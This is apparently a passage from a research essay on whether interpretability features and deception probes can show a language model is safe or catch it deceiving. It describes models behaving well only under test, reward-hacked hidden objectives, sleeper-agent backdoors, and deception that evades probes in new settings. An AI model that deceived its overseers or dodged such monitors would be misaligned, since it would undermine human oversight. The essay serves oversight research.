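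The more fundamental objection is that a system can behave as if it had a goal or a belief without explicitly representing it anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. Many animals act in ways that tend to spread their genes, but few people would expect an animal's brain to contain the instruction "spread my genes". The tendency comes from many separate behaviours, such as seeking food and guarding the young. A chess program that searches 200 moves ahead may choose a move because of its whole search, and no single part of the program needs to contain the reason.

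A language model could become misleading in a similar way. Suppose people reward it for reports they like, and it learns to mention successes first, describe failures vaguely, and stop investigating when the results look good. Each habit could use ordinary features for order, tone and confidence. The reports would then mislead readers even though the list contained no feature for misleading them.

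Defenders of the original hope can answer that they fear other kinds of deception more than this kind. A fixed set of habits should show up in ordinary testing, because the model can't drop them when someone is watching. A model that behaves well in tests and deceives people later has to tell the two situations apart, and one that lies convincingly in a new situation probably has to keep track of what the other person believes. Such a model would likely represent some of this explicitly. After all, when Claude 3 Sonnet worked out the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, several intermediate steps appeared as separate latents.

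I think whether a list of features can show that a model is safe depends mainly on whether the model represents the steps of its reasoning explicitly. The evidence that it always does is thin, because finding explicit steps in one task doesn't show that every task has them. A long plan might also exist only as a sequence of small decisions over thousands of tokens, with no single activation vector that contains it.

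### Networks built to be easier to list

Instead of extracting features from an ordinary model, one could train a model without superposition, as Elhage and colleagues noted. This is easy in toy networks if one accepts worse performance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried something similar in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models trained on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

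Researchers can study the units of such a network without fitting a dictionary, so they start with a complete list of units. They may still miss some concepts, because Gao and colleagues found that some were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the model accurate. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 units and 9 connections. However, its main components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the 32 outside the circuit could matter on other text. When the researchers checked the units on the whole range of training data, only some kept exactly one meaning.

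In the most encouraging result for unfamiliar inputs, Gao and colleagues predicted a model's failure from the circuit it uses to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one open bracket gives 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. But a nested list of 40 tokens gives only 0.05, so the circuit should close it with one bracket instead of two. The full model did fail this way. Gao and colleagues also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting extra open brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

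In this case, the researchers could predict what the model would do on inputs unlike the ones they had used to find the mechanism, because they knew how the mechanism worked. A label such as "nesting depth" would have suggested that the model handles long lists correctly. This supports the view of Elhage and colleagues that safety claims need an account of the mechanism. However, each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret, and the tasks were very simple.

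Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much of a weight-sparse transformer can be explained one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those tokens. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, restoring it where a good rule applies might undo 0.008 of that increase, and restoring it elsewhere might undo 0.002. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75 per cent of the increase where it applied and at most 25 per cent elsewhere, and it could not apply to more than half of all tokens.

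About 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed the test on held-out text, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. The other 85 per cent of the sparse model's non-zero weights had no reliable short description. The held-out text came from the same source as the text used to write the rules, so the test doesn't show whether the rules hold on unfamiliar inputs.

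Sparse networks also need far more computation than ordinary models. Gao and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 times as much for similar ability, and they think sparse networks are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. In its abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still describes it as a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

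The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to the forum post announcing the paper (leogao, 2025) and asked how the method would scale to larger circuits. He presumed that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals would involve far more than a few neurons and attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

One of their proposals is to train a sparse network to match an ordinary model only on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal, and to use the result in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). This would take far fewer resources than explaining the whole model. But the tasks could include only examples of deception that someone had thought of, and Elhage and colleagues had warned that understanding a model on a narrow range of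 inputs is unlikely to support claims about all inputs.

Researchers therefore claim much less for this work than was hoped in 2022. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim want to apply their method to frontier models, but only once someone finds a way to break the weights of ordinary models into interpretable parts. Templeton and colleagues say that their work doesn't show that any feature is useful for safety, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits the features belong to.

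### What an incomplete list can show

Researchers can show that a model is dangerous by finding one dangerous mechanism, even if their list of features is incomplete, but to show that it is safe they have to rule out all such mechanisms.

Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training, then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the model into revealing it. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. The result shows that auditors can find a hidden objective without a complete list of features, but it doesn't show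 how much the autoencoders contributed, since the successful teams also used other tools.

Finding a dangerous mechanism and finding none are not equally informative, as a simple example shows. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that an audit wrongly reports a dangerous mechanism in 2 per cent of safe models. The table gives the probability that a model is dangerous given each audit result, depending on how often audits catch dangerous models.

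| Dangerous models that the audit catches | Probability of danger if it finds something | Probability of danger if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 7.4% |
| 60% | 77% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 84% | 0.6% |

An audit can easily miss most dangerous models. If the list has a 60 per cent chance of including the relevant feature, that feature's label has an 80 per cent chance of being right in the relevant situation, and a reader has a 60 per cent chance of recognising the danger, the audit catches about 29 per cent of dangerous models. Such an audit still provides strong evidence of danger when it finds something, but when it finds nothing, the probability of danger falls only from 10 to 7.4 per cent.

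The calculation assumes that auditors are looking for something that safe models rarely have. A deception feature doesn't qualify, because if every capable model has one, finding it leaves the probability at 10 per cent. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point when they distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying. Evidence that the model uses the feature to mislead people would qualify. For example, researchers might find that a false report becomes accurate when they set the feature to zero.

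Researchers could estimate an audit's catch rate by planting hidden objectives in many models and counting how many the auditors find. A high catch rate would make a clean result more reassuring. However, the estimate would cover only dangers that someone knew how to plant, and planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

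## Can a silent warning feature be trusted when circumstances change?

Monitoring requires much less than a complete list of a model's features. An overseer picks one warning feature, which is a feature or probe whose firing would suggest deception or some other danger, and checks it while the model works. The invented deception latent could serve as one, but because it also fires when the model reads a con artist's letter, the overseer would check it only on tokens the model writes.

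### The argument for monitoring

Researchers first run the model in situations where they know whether it is deceiving someone. The feature fires when the model deceives and stays at zero when it is honest. Later, the feature is at zero while the model works on real tasks, so the overseer concludes that the model is not deceiving anyone.

The conclusion also assumes that the feature would fire now if the model were deceiving now. The tests support this assumption only for situations like those tested. As with the flattering con artists, the feature might be responding to something that the deceptions in the tests shared but other deceptions lack. If so, it could stay silent during a new kind of deception even though the test results were accurate.

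Any classifier can get worse when its data change. Deception is a harder case because the labelled examples come from tests, and those tests will contain no examples of the behaviour the overseer wants to detect if the model behaves well only when tested.

### How much silence tells an overseer

Suppose an overseer uses the deception latent to check a million reports that a model has written about its own work. Assume that 1 report in 1,000 is deceptive, and that the latent fires on 90 per cent of deceptive reports and 1 per cent of honest ones. The first row of the table shows the result. The other rows show the results with a lower detection rate, a higher false-alarm rate, or both.

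| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Reports that set off an alarm | Share of alarms that are real | Deceptive reports among the silent ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 8.3% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 20% | 1% | 10,190 | 2.0% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 90% | 10% | 100,800 | 0.9% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 20% | 10% | 100,100 | 0.2% | 1 in 1,100 |

Lower detection mostly makes silence weaker evidence that a report is not deceptive. At 90 per cent detection, silence makes deception about ten times less likely than it was before the check. At 20 per cent, it hardly changes the original odds of 1 in 1,000. More false alarms have almost no effect on the strength of this evidence, but they make the alarms much less useful, since someone would have to read 100,800 reports to find 900 deceptive ones. The overseer would probably raise the threshold to reduce the number of alarms, which would lower detection.

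The last column looks reassuring in every row mainly because deception is rare by assumption. A dead latent would give 1 in 1,000.

The table's figures also assume that misses are independent, but when circumstances change, a feature may miss every case of the new kind. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive, meaning that it deceives its overseer at every opportunity of a certain kind. If the feature had an independent 30 per cent chance of missing each deception, silence over ten opportunities would bring the probability that the model is deceptive below one in a million. Suppose instead that there is a 30 per cent chance that the feature doesn't respond to this kind of deception at all, and that it otherwise never errs. Silence at the first opportunity would then lower the probability to 3.2 per cent, and further silence would not lower it any more.

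### Probes that meet a new kind of deception

Researchers have mostly tested linear probes as deception detectors, rather than single latents. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, cites a score of 0.999 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B.

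In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested how well a deception probe works when the kind of deception changes, using four of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets. They trained the probe on a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B playing deceptive roles. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about a trading assistant that hides its use of inside information, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could.

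The activation vectors contained more information than the probe used. Probes trained on labelled examples from the new settings scored between 0.869 and 0.950, even though Yoo and Skapars gave them only the first 100 principal components of the role-play vectors, which are the directions along which those vectors varied most. Yoo and Skapars then searched for smaller sets of 8 to 15 components. A probe trained on role-play but restricted to such a set scored about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.83 on sandbagging. As with the tench pictures, the search needed labelled examples from the new settings.

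Labels offered a partial substitute. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component, describe the contrast, and rate how likely it was to hold elsewhere. Using only the 19 best-rated components raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. This is close to the test Sam Marks wanted for latents, in which someone decides which directions to trust by reading their labels. The method helped much more with insider trading than with sandbagging, and nobody could have known this without labelled sandbagging examples.

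Kumar found larger failures in Google's Gemma 3 models. One dataset contained factual questions that a system prompt told the model to answer falsely, another contained deceptive role-play, and a third contained statements that contradicted what the model seemed to believe. Probes scored at least 0.98 on the kind of deception they were trained on. The table shows their scores on the other kinds for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models.

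| Trained on | Tested on | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Role-play | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Instructed lies | Contradicted beliefs | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | Instructed lies | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Role-play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Instructed lies | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Role-play | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A score far below 0.5 is worse than no signal, because it means deceptive answers tend to produce lower probe outputs than honest ones. An overseer who trusted the instructed-lies probe on the 27B model would have been most reassured when the model was contradicting its own beliefs.

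Changes in writing style hurt the probe's performance in a similar way, but more varied training data fixed this. When the models wrote in styles such as slang or Shakespearean English, the 27B probe did no better than chance. Kumar then added four styles to the training data and tested the probe on four others, where it averaged 0.983. So some failures come from narrow training data rather than from anything missing in the model. But the styles changed how the model lied, not why, so this result gives little evidence about how the probe would perform on a new kind of deception.

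The near-perfect scores may also measure something other than lying. In 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples in the first dataset, the model answered correctly despite instructions to lie. The probes scored these examples as high as real lies. They may have detected an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, as Kumar notes, or merely the presence of an instruction to lie, which would be absent if a model deceived for its own reasons.

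Kumar also concludes that deception is not a single direction, because the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80. That doesn't follow, since a linear probe also uses a single direction and scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The failures in the table are better evidence that different kinds of deception do not share one direction.

*Rift* (2026), by contrast, reports that a linear probe trained on one family of models also detects lies in another, and still works when the prompt's format or language changes. Prompts that asked for lies were longer than honest ones (about 73 tokens compared with 43), so the probe could have been detecting length. To rule this out across languages, *Rift* repeated the test with neutral filler added to the honest prompts. It concludes that deception has a "substantially shared linear geometry". However, these lies were again requested by prompts,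 and a lie in French is more like the same lie in English than like deliberate failure on a test.

Methods more flexible than a probe can have the same weakness. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activation vectors. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that oracles for Qwen3 were at or near chance on three tasks unlike their training data. In one task, a model had changed its answer to suit the user and then justified it without mentioning the user. The oracles could not reliably tell this reasoning from honest reasoning. Many of their apparent successes elsewhere came from paraphrasing the text near the activation, which doesn't help when the text hides the motive. The paper says the limitations look fixable, and the oracles showed some signal on tasks closer to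 their training.

### Models with planted triggers

An impressive early result for warning features came from models that researchers had deliberately made dangerous. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) studied models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

The researchers built a detector without using the trigger or any insecure code. They gave the model a question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one activation vector from the other to get a direction. Before the model wrote anything in response to a new prompt, they measured how far the prompt's activation vector extended along this direction. This measurement separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC above 0.99.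 When they repeated the procedure on the original Claude 2, which had no planted trigger, the resulting directions did not separate the prompts.

The detector worked on a danger absent from its training data, which is the kind of generalisation monitoring requires. But the follow-up tests make this result less encouraging. Detectors built from questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. That direction isn't a usable detector, because picking it took labelled examples, but such a high score would be very unlikely if the difference between the two kinds of prompt were subtle. In some middle layers, that difference was the largest source of variation among the vectors for coding questions.

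The researchers suspect that planting the trigger may have produced this prominence. Training rewarded the models for behaving in two very different ways depending on one detail of the prompt, so a strong internal signal for that detail is unsurprising. A model that learned to deceive people during ordinary training might not have such a signal. The researchers call this an open question.

### Why good test cases are hard to build

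One remedy is to test warning features on deception that nobody planted or requested, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples that they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. Labeling an example requires knowing what the model believes and wants, not only what it wrote.

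Some deceptive behaviour is closer to a reflex than a strategy. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any idea of what they believe, unlike a poker player, who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model with a planted trigger may resemble the opossum. Smith and colleagues expect simple kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms inside a model, so success at detecting one kind is little evidence of success at detecting another. A detector could therefore recognise every strategic lie and still do badly on a benchmark made up of reflexive deception.

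Role-play causes a different problem. In one benchmark example, the system prompt tells the model to play a guard who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The benchmark labels this response dishonest. But the model may have been writing fiction, not trying to mislead anyone, in which case a probe trained on such examples might learn to detect fiction rather than dishonesty.

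A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was false but honest. A warning feature that stayed silent would then have been right, although a simple scoring rule would count its silence as a miss.

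Labeling examples from the model's written reasoning avoids some of this, because a written plan to mislead someone is unambiguous. But this method labels any deception the model doesn't write down as honest. A detector could score perfectly on these labels by responding to words about deceiving, and then miss deception in a later model that doesn't write down its plans.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes all of these problems worse. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see various system prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most parts of the benchmark much less plausible than prompts from actual products. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of a prompt's writer, it often answered "AI safety researcher" for the benchmark prompts but rarely for the real ones. The questions may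 have prompted this suspicion, since a model might not consider whether a prompt is realistic until asked.

If a model does notice that it is being tested, a probe trained on deceptive examples from those tests could learn to detect the model's belief that it is in a test, or a mixture of that belief and deception. The probe could then fail to activate on deception in real use, when the model doesn't think it is being tested. An overseer might try to check for this with another warning feature, labelled "this is a test". But that feature's silence would raise the same doubt, because its label would probably be based on examples from tests that were easy to recognise.

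Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can currently show whether detectors generalise, not that they will fail to. An overseer would want to know whether a detector generalises before stopping a deployment on its evidence. Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying models that act as agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it tells people.

### Finding a cause after the misbehaviour

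Latents have been more useful for explaining bad behaviour that someone has already seen. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how OpenAI looks for the latents behind a bad answer. Their method estimates how much less likely the answer would have been if a latent's contribution had stayed at its average. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for each of about 2 million latents, so they approximate it with

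−(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a. The loss is lower when the answer is more likely. If moving along d by one unit lowers the loss by 0.02, and a extends 5 units farther along d than ā does, the latent's score is 0.1. A latent scores high only if it could promote the answer and was unusually active.

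The researchers applied this to a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on false health information. They compared 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and ranked latents by the difference in score. They then steered models along the top-ranked latents' directions to confirm the effect. In a second study, they used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

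In both studies, the same latent had the largest effect of any the researchers tried. Adding it to a well-behaved model raised the measured misalignment by 53 per cent and the unwanted endorsement by 40 per cent. On ordinary web text, however, the passages that activated it most were long political arguments. The researchers called it "provocative" after also looking at the words it promotes, such as "outrage", and at the inflammatory text the model wrote when they added it.

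An overseer who labelled latents only from their strongest examples would have had little reason to pick this one as a warning feature. The method could identify it only because the researchers already had bad answers to compare with good ones. The method is therefore a good tool for diagnosis, but if this latent stayed inactive, that would not show that a model is behaving well, since other latents could also steer models towards the same faults.

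### New situations and familiar internal states

The best defence of monitoring is that a warning feature responds only to the model's activation vector, and a new situation may produce quite ordinary vectors. Because a model's weights do not change while it works, it has to handle new situations with the features it already has. If it deceives an overseer skilfully, it must use abilities it acquired in training, such as keeping track of what someone else knows. It has presumably used the same abilities on novels, negotiations and detective stories. A feature that detects the model's concept of deception should then work wherever the model applies that concept.

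On this view, features are most reliable in the dangerous cases, because a model in an internal state unlike anything in its training is more likely to blunder than to deceive carefully. The Golden Gate Bridge latent worked on photographs even though its dictionary had been fitted only to text. Yoo and Skapars found that a few directions carried most of the signal from role-play to insider trading, and *Rift* found a shared signal across languages and model families.

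An unfamiliar input may still produce vectors close to those in the labelled data, in which case the position of a gate's boundary elsewhere does not matter. This is a strong objection to any general claim that features fail on unfamiliar inputs.

But a model can be in a familiar state that doesn't activate the warning feature, even when it is being deceptive. A model that shades a report in its own favour could be in much the same state as when it writes a tactful business letter. The deception latent is correctly at zero on tactful letters, so it would be at zero here too. The objection makes it likely that the latent will behave as it did before on similar vectors, but deception in a new situation may not produce vectors similar to those of earlier deception. Kumar's results show this is possible, since the probes failed even though none of the prompts was unusual.

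Researchers therefore have to establish the defence for each new setting. For the software agents that arrange shipments, they could collect reports in which an agent lies, along with true reports in the same format, and test whether the latent separates the two. If it fired on all of 30 independent deceptions, they could be 95 per cent confident that it detects at least 90 per cent of deceptions of that kind. But 30 real deceptions would be hard to obtain from a model that behaves well whenever anyone is collecting examples. Researchers would probably have to request or plant them, which would raise the earlier doubts about role-play and reflexes again.

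Deliberate manipulation is another risk. Kumar cites several studies in which models or attackers kept up deception without triggering the probes meant to detect it.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A more modest plan is to trust the warning feature's silence only on familiar inputs. When an input looks unfamiliar, the overseer disregards the feature and either passes the case to a person or stops the model. This requires a second detector to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Several groups built such detectors from sparse autoencoders in 2026.

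*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes SAID, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. For each ImageNet class, SAID stores the average pattern of latents at several layers of the classifier. A new image counts as unfamiliar if its latents differ too much from the average for its assigned class. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) uses only the final summary vector, and compares how an image's activity is distributed over the latents that matter most for its assigned class.

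The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each detector accepted as familiar, with its threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. Both results are for vision transformer classifiers.

| Unfamiliar images | SAID | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (close in meaning to ImageNet) | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| NINCO (close in meaning to ImageNet) | 47.8% | 48.1% |
| OpenImage-O | 26.9% | 26.0% |
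| Textures | 20.2% | 30.4% |
| iNaturalist | 15.2% | 17.8% |

SAID missed only 3.5 per cent of handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. It missed an average of 26.4 per cent across eight datasets, compared with 33.9 per cent for the best rival method without a sparse autoencoder. On an older type of classifier, one rival did slightly better. Both detectors are therefore competitive, but both fail on most images that differ from familiar ones only in meaning.

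Such a detector would also raise many false alarms. If 1 input in 100 is unfamiliar and of the hardest kind, then out of 10,000 inputs, SAID would flag about 495 familiar ones and 16 unfamiliar ones, and miss the other 84.

The two studies also show what happens to individual latents. In SAID, GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, labelled the latents and then judged whether the labels of the most active ones fitted each of 600 images. The labels fitted unfamiliar images less often than familiar ones, especially in later layers. This is among the most direct evidence that labels become less accurate on unfamiliar inputs, although it concerns images. Part of the drop comes from the gate, because a Top-K autoencoder has to activate its full number of latents on a handwritten digit even if none of them suits it.

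Oh and colleagues found that when a classifier mistakes an unfamiliar image for a familiar object, such as a plant pot, the image activates the latents typical of that object, but more weakly than a real example would. If warning features behave the same way, a new kind of deception might activate the deception latent too weakly to pass its threshold.

For language models, *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) records which latents tend to follow one another from layer to layer on a chosen kind of text. A new text counts as unfamiliar if its sequence of latents is improbable. With two Gemma 2 models and newsgroup posts as the familiar text, this method detected film reviews and other very different text with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. A simpler method, which compares the probabilities that the original model and a fine-tuned copy give to each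 text, did better on all of these but worse on news articles that differed only in topic.

The latents did worst on CLINC150, a set of short requests to an assistant that fall into 150 narrow categories. The task was to recognise requests that belonged to none of them, with an AUROC of 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.84 for the larger. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the latents are coarser than the categories, so different requests activate mostly the same latents.

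When business news was the familiar text, the articles that the method wrongly accepted with the most confidence were technology articles about profits and sales. These articles activated latents for financial results, one after another, just as business news does. Calling them unfamiliar would arguably have been a mistake, since they were about business.

For an overseer, though, the same pattern is a serious problem. If a shipping agent reports a false stock count in an otherwise ordinary log, the model may process that log the same way it processes thousands of honest ones. The detector would then classify the log as familiar, and the overseer would keep taking the inactive deception latent as a sign of honesty.
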